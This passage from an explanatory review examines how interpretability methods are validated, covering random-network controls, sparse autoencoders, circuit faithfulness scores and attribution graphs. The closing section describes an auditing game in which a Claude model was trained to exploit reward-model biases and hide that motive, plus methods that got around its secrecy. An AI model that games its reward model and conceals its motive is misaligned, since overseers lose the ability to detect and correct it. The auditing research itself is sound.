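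- **Parts of speech.** Probes identified nouns, verbs and so on in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.
- **Location.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. The later layers of the trained model clearly beat the random ones.

The sentiment result shows that probe accuracy well above guessing was not evidence that BERT represents sentiment. BERT may still represent it, because the probes used an average over all the words in a sentence, and the trained model's advantage grew in later layers.

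In the location test, the random networks kept the trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. These alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the figure fell to about 38% after the random layers. The test therefore measured only what the trained layers added to the geographic information already in the embeddings. Randomising only one block of layers, or using a partly trained model, would test something different.

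### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers often judge an SAE by whether its features have clear meanings. There may be tens of thousands of features, so a language model usually describes them and another run of a model checks the descriptions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this procedure with a negative control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

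They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. In two versions, they replaced the weights with noise of the same mean and variance, in one case including the embeddings and in the other leaving them unchanged. The third was the model before training. They sampled 100 features from each SAE, and a Llama model described each feature from passages that activated it. The Llama model then received passages with some words marked and predicted, from the description alone, whether those words had activated the feature.

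The scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially in the larger models. Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model with each word's embedding replaced by fresh noise every time the word appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that the scoring procedure could detect meaningless features.

The likely reason is that a random network still carries information about which word it received. A feature that responds only to "bank" has a clear and accurate description, whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens, using entropy:

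H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token i. A feature that responds only to "bank" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. The usual scores had missed this difference.

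Heap and colleagues' result limits what we can conclude from an average description score, but they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing real in trained models. A feature for a single word may even be a faithful account of the little that a random network does. However, anyone who cites a feature for "deception" or "villainy" needs evidence that it responds to more than a few telltale words.

Some SAE results have passed similar controls. Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and others, who found that description scores distinguished trained one-layer networks from random ones, and Karvonen and others, who found that SAEs recovered much more structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents a variant that aims for both few active features and sparse connections between features before and after a computation. The connections were always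 much sparser in trained language models than in random ones, and the new method's advantage over ordinary SAEs was larger in the trained models. These differences are stronger evidence of learned structure than a good label is, although a sparse connection can still be hard to interpret.

### Trained and random autoencoders

Another control leaves the language model intact and randomises part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in activation space. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed one of these parts at random values and trained the rest. In another version, they let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

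The first test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reproduce activations fairly well without finding most of the features that generated them.

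Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the comparison on real models uses scores. The table gives results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reproduces activations. Probing measures how accurately a single feature identifies a concept, and guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

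| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version with a decoder near its random start also scored 0.88 for feature clarity, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random versions match trained SAEs, but their more detailed results support this less strongly. They made 30 comparisons for each measure across two language models, with three training runs per SAE. The trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of probing and 20 of causal editing.

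The most successful random version was also only partly random, because its directions could turn until their cosine similarity with their starting points fell to 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction starts almost at right angles to any given feature, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. Turning 37 degrees towards the feature can raise this to about √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these directions almost certainly cannot reach a real feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough to score well. Under a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31, the causal editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, so partial matches of this kind probably don't explain the whole result.

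The causal editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53 at a later layer of Gemma and in a Llama model, so a tie between trained and random SAEs there may only mean that neither could make the edit. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a judgment of SAEs themselves.

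### AxBench and simple ways to steer

A method can beat a random control and still do worse than a much simpler method. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simple methods on two Gemma models, using 500 concepts from published lists of SAE feature descriptions. It tested how well the methods could detect each concept in text and make the model include it in answers to unrelated instructions.

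The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random passage with the concept higher than a random passage without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

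| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means takes the average activation for text with the concept and subtracts the average for text without it. This simple method beat SAEs at both detection and steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the SAE feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. The rise in detection suggests that many of the original descriptions were poor. But counting words did almost as well at detection, so that task may not have required much understanding of the text.

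The linear probe was one of the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering, so a direction that can be used to detect a concept can't necessarily be used to control it.

Prompting worked best for steering, but it doesn't explain what happens inside the network. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also object that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because the model was trained to follow instructions. They thought AxBench had underestimated SAEs and tried a different way to label features. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball", and looked for features whose activity best matched each tag. They discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each.

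With these changes, SAEs scored close to LoRA but still below prompting. Even when Jørgensen and Hansen selected features only by how well they matched the tags, steering with those features often produced the expected topic. This supports the view that useful features had been missed because their descriptions were poor. However, Jørgensen and Hansen tested concepts for which they had already found a good feature, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled theirs from a published list. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also needs labelled data, which SAEs were meant to do without.

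### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to ignore superficial patterns and so work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained probes on harmful and harmless requests to a Gemma 2 chatbot, some disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They then tested the probes on other datasets and new jailbreaks.

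An ordinary linear probe on the whole activation was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data well. A probe on about 20 features handled familiar prompts but did noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on unfamiliar prompts when they used the SAE's reconstruction of an activation instead of the activation itself, which suggests the SAE had lost relevant information.

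These results contributed to the team's decision to give SAE research a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached similar conclusions over a wider range of datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). In a related post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe several apparent successes for SAEs that disappeared once they found a strong, simple baseline. They also doubt that reconstructing activations better makes newer SAEs more useful for such tasks.

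Sam Marks, who later co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, disagreed with part of the DeepMind team's interpretation. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, because the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few understandable concepts. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features, for instance by removing the gender features from a system that guesses people's professions from their biographies. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words had since turned out to work well on that task too.

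Neel Nanda, of the DeepMind team, replied that his view rested on several failed applications and known flaws in SAEs, not on this experiment alone. He would have accepted a small gap, but thought one this large meant that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. The team acknowledged that the model might have no single concept of harmful intent, and that the linear probe might combine many other concepts. In that case, the SAE could be faithful and still make a poor detector.

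SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the data before comparing the methods, so the linear probe benefited too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without SAEs, but Smith and colleagues doubted they would have noticed this one with linear probes alone. A feature can be a useful clue about a model or its data before anyone has shown it is part of a correct explanation.

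### Errors that a control can miss

An explanation that passes a random control may still be wrong. The location probes passed in Pythia's later layers, but as with any probe, the model may not use the information they decode.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also illustrates a different problem with a tiny network whose input X is either 0 or 1. The network copies X to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either contains a 1, so the output always equals X. Suppose a researcher claims that A carries the answer. Setting B to 0 leaves the output equal to X, which seems to confirm the claim. A random network would be unlikely to do as well, so the explanation would probably pass that control too. But the same kind of evidence supports the claim that B carries the answer, because the output also still equals X when A is set to 0.

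Setting B to 1 when X is 0 reveals the mistake, because the output changes to 1, which should not happen if only A matters. Setting A to 1 instead has the same effect, which rules out the explanation that only B matters. Only an explanation that includes both A and B predicts all the results. It is easy to see which places to change in this network, but in a large language model, backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions would reveal them.

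## Intervention experiments on circuits and attribution graphs

Backup routes also exist in real language models. Researchers found one of the first known examples in GPT-2, in the circuit from the earlier example, which completes a sentence by naming Mary as the person to whom John gave a drink. On the circuit account, the model finds the name that occurs twice and outputs the other one. A natural rival explanation is that GPT-2 knows John would not give a drink to himself. Researchers have tested this circuit in more ways than almost any other, so it is a good guide to what such tests can establish.

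### Ways to intervene

The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, while an MLP processes each token position separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which all later components read.

Researchers often measure the effect of an intervention using the logit difference between two tokens. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it turns scores into probabilities. If the logit of "Mary" is 3.5 higher than that of "John", the model gives "Mary" about 33 times the probability of "John" (e^3.5 ≈ 33).

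In an ablation, researchers delete what a component contributes and measure how the output changes. They can do this in several ways:

- **Zero ablation** sets the component's activation to zero.
- **Mean ablation** replaces it with its average over a set of reference inputs.
- **Resample ablation** replaces it with the activation from another input.

Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the activation's usual level. Mean ablation preserves whatever the reference inputs have in common. For example, if every reference sentence leads up to a name but the names differ, mean ablation removes information about which name comes next but keeps the information that the next word is a name.

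In activation patching, another name for the interchange intervention, researchers might save one component's activation while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and paste it into the same component while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps the model recall where a landmark is.

Patching a component affects everything that reads from it. Path patching changes only what one component passes to a chosen receiver. Suppose a head sends information both to a second head and directly to the output. If patching the direct path leaves the answer unchanged but patching the path to the second head alters it, the first head affects the answer through the second.

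A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour. It is sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when researchers ablate everything else. It is complete if it contains every part the model uses for the task, including backups. If a model has two parallel routes to the same answer, one route alone is sufficient but neither necessary nor complete. Barez and colleagues report that small circuits are rarely both necessary and sufficient, and that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

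### The faithfulness score

Researchers often summarise sufficiency in one number:

faithfulness = (C − B) / (M − B)

The score is (C − B)/(M − B), where M is the full model's logit difference, C is the logit difference when only the circuit is intact, and B is the baseline when everything is ablated. If C is 3.0, B is 0.2 and M is 3.5, the score is 2.8/3.3, or about 0.85.

Now suppose the researchers switch from mean to resample ablation, and C falls to 2.4 and B to −0.1. The score becomes 2.5/3.6, or about 0.69, although neither the model nor the circuit has changed.

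The score can also exceed 1, for instance when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. It falls below 0 when the circuit does worse than the baseline, and it becomes erratic when M and B are nearly equal. Barez and colleagues mention a newer version that stays between 0 and 1.

### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They used many sentences of the same kind, and GPT-2 gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of them. They compared these with sentences containing three different names, which have no obvious answer.

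Wang and colleagues first used path patching to find a few heads in the last layers that directly affected the output. These "name mover" heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to. The researchers checked the copying by calculating what the heads would output if they attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

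Wang and colleagues then looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found four that make the name movers attend less to "John". Those four depend on earlier heads that detect the repeated name. The whole circuit has 26 heads. When they ablated all the other heads, the average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it, without subtracting a baseline.

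Wang and colleagues found the backups when they removed all the name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They suspect the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

They included eight backup heads in the circuit, then tested its completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the two. Removing random heads, or all the heads with one role, barely changed how well the circuit matched the model. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations of heads, the gap between the two reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The model must therefore have other ways to do the task that the circuit does not include.

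A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that work against the answer, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit, but it failed the completeness test even with heads removed at random. Choosing between the two circuits by sufficiency would have favoured the less complete explanation.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If GPT-2 relies on finding the repeated name, mentioning Mary twice should lead to more errors. They tested passages in which John and Mary go to a store, Mary has a good day, and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, with the model left to fill in the recipient's name. GPT-2 ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the middle sentence. When the middle sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

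Here the circuit and the natural story make different predictions. Someone who knows that John would not give himself the milk has no reason to change their answer because Mary had a good day. The result shows that the story is not a full explanation, although GPT-2 still preferred the right name in about three-quarters of cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what the heads do on these sentences.

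*Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026) repeated part of the analysis on 50 prompts. Removing six important heads reduced the logit difference by only 22% on average, which Mahale attributes to backups. But removing six random heads reduced it by 29%, so this experiment is weak evidence for the circuit or its backups. The 100% sufficiency score is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because Mahale added up the heads' individual contributions instead of running the heads alone.

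### Testing what each part does

A faithfulness score tests which parts matter, but not whether researchers have correctly described what those parts do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), inspired by work on the indirect-object circuit, presents a method that tests both.

Suppose a network takes three numbers, and someone hypothesizes that part A checks whether the first is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and the network outputs "true" if either check succeeds. Under this hypothesis, the third number and another part, C, do not matter. On the input (5, 6, 7), a tester can then replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3, and C's activation with one from any input. Causal scrubbing makes all the allowed replacements at once, using many randomly chosen inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as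 well as before.

Redwood Research tried this on a small model that checks whether brackets are balanced. Two versions of the explanation, which specified the roles of different heads, preserved 88% and 84% of the model's performance, where 0% is the result with randomly shuffled labels. The combined version preserved only 72%. More specific explanations allow more replacements, so they have more ways to fail.

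It also tested induction, in which a model continues a pattern it has already seen. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", for example, the model should predict "ley". The standard explanation is that one head marks each token with the token before it, and a second head uses these marks to find what followed the current token last time. In a two-layer model, this explanation preserved 35% of the performance. The figure rose to 86% when the researchers expanded the explanation to include the second head matching three consecutive tokens and using some additional information from the first layer.

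Causal scrubbing can still pass a wrong hypothesis. If two properties always occur together in the test data, the method cannot show which one a component detects. It may also give too high a score to an explanation that omits components working against the answer, like those in the indirect-object circuit.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a good score. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that it was unclear whether a low score meant that an explanation was basically wrong or only missing minor factors. He described the results for the indirect-object circuit as "mediocre" and said that the group had stopped working on interpretability because of the negative findings. In the same discussion, one reader worried that the method was too strict, while another had found that an explanation of how tiny models do modular arithmetic held up well. Shlegeris came to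 prefer judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as finding inputs that fool the model.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, remeasured the faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit with different methods. The original researchers had obtained a score of 87% by mean-ablating whole heads at particular token positions. Other reasonable choices produced scores above 100% or below 0%.

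Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating every token position gave lower scores than ablating specific positions. Ablating individual connections gave higher scores than ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues consider ablating individual connections at specific positions the best match for the hypothesis, because the circuit is defined by connections at particular positions. The median score with this method was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

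A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The original researchers averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher scores.

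Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

They argue that some of these differences arise because each ablation method tests the circuit on a different task. Zero ablation removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit must include the components that compute it. Mean ablation preserves that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name.

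Whether a connection belongs in a circuit can depend on the ablation method. One example comes from a tiny model that outputs the share of x's in the text so far. Its workings are known because its designers compiled it from a short program. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and resample ablation does not, so the connection belongs in the circuit only under zero ablation. Earlier researchers had searched for circuits automatically with resample ablation, but judged the results against a circuit that was correct for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used resample ablation for both the search and the reference circuit, and adapted two of the three search methods to work on connections, all three found the circuit perfectly.

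### Hypothesis tests and stability

Another approach is to set out in advance what an ideal circuit should do. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half the inputs. Shi and colleagues allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
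- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should have no relation to the original model's performance.
- **Minimality.** The circuit should have no unnecessary connections. To find out how little an unnecessary connection matters, they added random ones to the circuit and measured the effect of removing them again.

Two circuits that researchers built by hand into small models passed all three tests. The indirect-object circuit failed all three, as did a GPT-2 circuit that completes phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. A circuit for induction in a small model passed the tests of independence and minimality.

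The indirect-object circuit nevertheless matched the model better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's connections, and about half of those in the circuit that compares years, with little effect on how well each circuit matched the model.

Tests of necessity were less reliable. For both GPT-2 circuits, removing the circuit by one common method did more damage than removing every connection in the model, but this did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that measuring the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality. Their own tests also have a weakness, because a circuit passes the first two when the data show no clear difference, and they did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference.

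Researchers now often search for circuits automatically, which adds further choices. One method starts at the output, patches each connection in turn and discards those whose effect is below a threshold. The result depends on the threshold and the order of the patches. A faster method estimates all the effects at once from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes, but it can miss effects that depend on several connections together. Other methods use training to learn which connections to remove. They tend to find smaller circuits, but Barez and colleagues warn that these circuits can vary with chance and training settings such as the learning rate.

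For this reason, Barez and colleagues recommend testing stability by repeating an analysis with different random seeds, settings and wordings. They propose a score for rewording a prompt:

consistency = 1 − Var(s) / mean(s²)

One way to test a circuit is to check whether intervening on it has a similar effect across different wordings of the same task. The score is 1 − Var(s)/E[s²], where s is the effect for each wording. If two wordings give effects of 3 and 1, their variance is 1 and their mean square is 5, so the score is 0.8. Equal nonzero effects give 1, while effects of 2 and −2 give 0. A circuit that passes this test could still be incomplete, but one that fails describes how the model handles a particular wording more than how it does the task.

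Barez and colleagues also describe a 2026 method by Wu and Barez that finds a separate circuit for each prompt. This avoids averaging over prompts that the model handles differently, but a circuit for one prompt is weaker evidence about how the model does the task in general.

### The subspace illusion

Because features are directions in activation space, researchers also patch single directions, changing an activation's component along the chosen direction and leaving the rest unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can have the expected effect even if the direction plays no part in the model's normal computation.

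They explain this with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden numbers, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and computes

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal normally travels through h₃. The output does not depend on h₁, so h₁ is disconnected. The second number, h₂, is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1). A researcher patches in values from a run with input 5, where the hidden numbers are (5, 0, 5), but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so the patch adds 2 to each. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch changes the output only by activating a route that the network never uses, even though the result makes the chosen direction appear to carry the input.

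Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2. They patched between sentences that differed only in whether Mary or John came first, to make the model choose the wrong name. They used distributed alignment search to find the most effective direction in an MLP that the original researchers had not found important, and another in the residual stream, where the circuit passes on information about the names' positions.

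| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model, but patching one direction in it nearly halved the logit difference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect, though this part should not matter if the direction carries the information. The direction in the residual stream still worked without its disconnected part.

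MLPs are especially prone to this illusion. In GPT-2, each MLP computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output.

Other researchers had found that a small edit to a model's weights can change a fact the model recalls, even when the edit is to layers that do not seem to store that fact. Makelov and colleagues think the illusion also explains this result. The edit may work by activating a dormant route.

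Wu and others defended such explanations partly because they still predict the effects of interventions. Makelov and colleagues concede that their toy example depends partly on how the hidden layer is described, since rotating its axes makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that this reasoning does not work for the GPT-2 result, where the rotation would have to mix activations from different components. They also doubt that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel out, because almost every MLP between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair.

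If patching a "deception" direction makes a chatbot lie, researchers still need to check whether the chatbot uses that direction when it lies without the patch.

### How researchers build attribution graphs

The indirect-object circuit consists of whole heads, and its discoverers had to work out what each one did. Attribution graphs use features instead, which are easier to label. Ameisen and others at Anthropic published a method for building them in 2025. Barez and colleagues describe how it works:

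1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the output of every MLP with a small number of active features. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.
2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLPs and keep the original attention heads. This is the replacement model.
3. They run it on one prompt and record which features are active.
4. They calculate how strongly each active feature directly influences later ones. If a feature has an activity of 2, and each unit of activity adds 0.3 to the input of another feature, its influence is 0.6.
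5. They remove the weak connections and group related features, because the full graph is too large to read.

The transcoder only approximates the MLPs. The part it fails to reproduce is left as an error term without interpretable features, so the graph may cover only part of the computation. Even a transcoder that closely matches the MLPs' outputs could still misrepresent how they are computed, since Olah's toy transcoder gave the right output by a different method from the one it approximated.

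The calculation also holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graph shows what information the heads moved but not why they attended where they did. In the indirect-object circuit, an important step turns the name movers' attention away from "John". A graph with fixed attention would show "Mary" reaching the output but would leave out that step.

### From Dallas to Sacramento

An attribution graph is a hypothesis until someone tests it with an intervention. Lindsey and others at Anthropic (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the graph showed a feature for Texas becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* treats this experiment as the best available standard.

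If the model had memorised that questions about Dallas and capitals lead to "Austin", replacing Texas with California should not have produced the capital of California. The result supports the ordinary story that the model first works out the state and then its capital, and the experiment also identifies the intermediate step.

The Texas and California features belong to the transcoder, but the answer came from the original model. A replacement model that badly misrepresented the original would tend to predict effects that never appear, so the experiment also partly tests the replacement model. The swap may still have worked through a pathway that the original model does not normally use. The graph makes this less likely because it shows the Texas feature contributing to "Austin" before the intervention, but that evidence comes from the replacement model.

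### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and others also reported that Claude plans rhymes in advance. Although it writes one token at a time, they described it as choosing the final word before it starts the line, rather than looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the end. This resembles the story in which a chatbot secretly chooses a teapot at the start of twenty questions, but here researchers could look for the choice inside the network.

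Fraser-Taliente and others at Anthropic returned to the rhyming example in 2026 with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models that turn an activation into text and back. At the line break in a couplet, the text described an intention to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and turned both versions back into activations. They then steered the model with the difference between the two activations, and the line ended with "mouse" about half the time.

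The experiment supports the claim that the model's state at the line break can influence a later word. It is weaker evidence that the model had already chosen "rabbit". As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out about a similar experiment, the added difference carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond to it much as it would to an instruction in the prompt. A poet told to end a line with "mouse" would also change the line, whether or not they had already thought of "rabbit".

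## Tests on models whose hidden mechanism is known

In the rhyming experiment, nobody could directly check whether Claude had settled on "rabbit" before it began the line. Researchers can avoid this problem with a positive control, in which they build a model with a known mechanism and check whether an interpretability tool finds it. They use random networks to test whether a method reports structure that isn't there, and positive controls to test whether it misses real structure.

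Some researchers write the mechanism into a model's weights, so they know every step of the computation. Others train a language model to have a secret habit or motive. They then know the training data and the resulting behaviour, but not the computation that connects them. A tool that does well on this second kind of model has helped someone find the correct narrative account of it, but may not have described its circuits faithfully.

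### Networks with known circuits

*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. One program produced the tiny model mentioned earlier, which outputs the share of x's in the text so far. The program marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't, then averages the marks up to the current position. For the text "x a a x", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP does the marking and an attention head does the averaging, so a method for finding circuits should report both parts and the connection between them.

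Compiled parts can also test how well people understand an ordinary network. Researchers who think they know what a component does can compile their own version, swap it in and see whether the network still works. However, the compiler's designers concede that nobody is likely to ever compile a full language model. Compiled weights are also tidier than trained ones, because each variable gets its own numbers.

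The 86 small transformers in *InterpBench* (2024) are closer to ordinary networks because they learn their circuits through training. The training includes interchange interventions and penalises the network whenever its output after a swap differs from the algorithm's. With this penalty alone, parts outside the intended circuit could still affect the output, so the networks did not implement the circuits correctly. A stricter version that also penalises those effects succeeded.

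These networks provided a test of the automatic searches described in the previous section. ACDC, which patches connections one at a time, identified the true circuits substantially better than a method that learns which parts to remove. A refined version of the faster, gradient-based search did not differ significantly from ACDC. Each network runs only one small algorithm, while a language model does many things at once, so a good score here is weak evidence that a method will work on large models. A bad score is more informative, because a method that can't find a circuit in such a simple network is unlikely to find one in a chatbot.

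The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, 2025) compares methods mainly on ordinary language models, such as GPT-2 and Llama. In one part, methods search for the circuit behind a task, and those that estimate effects from gradients did well. In the other, methods have to locate a variable from a proposed algorithm for the task, such as the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. Distributed alignment search did best there, and SAE features did no better than raw neurons. The comparison favours distributed alignment search because it learns from examples of the variable it has to find, while an SAE learns its features without such examples. This part is also a weaker positive control than a compiled program, because nobody built the variable into the model.

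### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and others at Anthropic planted an objective, rather than a circuit, in a language model. RLHF usually relies on a reward model, a network that learns from people's ratings and then scores replies in their place. A chatbot can earn high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do this and not to reveal it.

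*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a model trained in two stages. The model first learned from invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as preferring recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal the reason.

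The five remaining biases help to distinguish a motive from a collection of habits. A model that had only picked up 47 habits would not be expected to follow the other five, while one that aims to please reward models should follow any bias it knows about. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Training on the other biases also made this model exploit the five it had only read about, which supports the explanation that it has a general motive.

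In the original game, four teams investigated the model without knowing its motive or how the model had acquired it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the motive. Between them they used SAEs, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to get around the model's secrecy. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. The result does not show which kind of access mattered, because no team had the weights without the data or the data without the weights.

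Some of the clues required no access to the model's internals. The secrecy training covered what the model wrote as the assistant, but researchers could ask it to write the user's next message instead. In the original model, 1.2% of these messages revealed something about reward-model biases. Researchers also gave it a description of an assistant that behaved oddly and had it complete the explanation, which worked 11.4% of the time. Neither method worked on the Llama version after its secrecy training.

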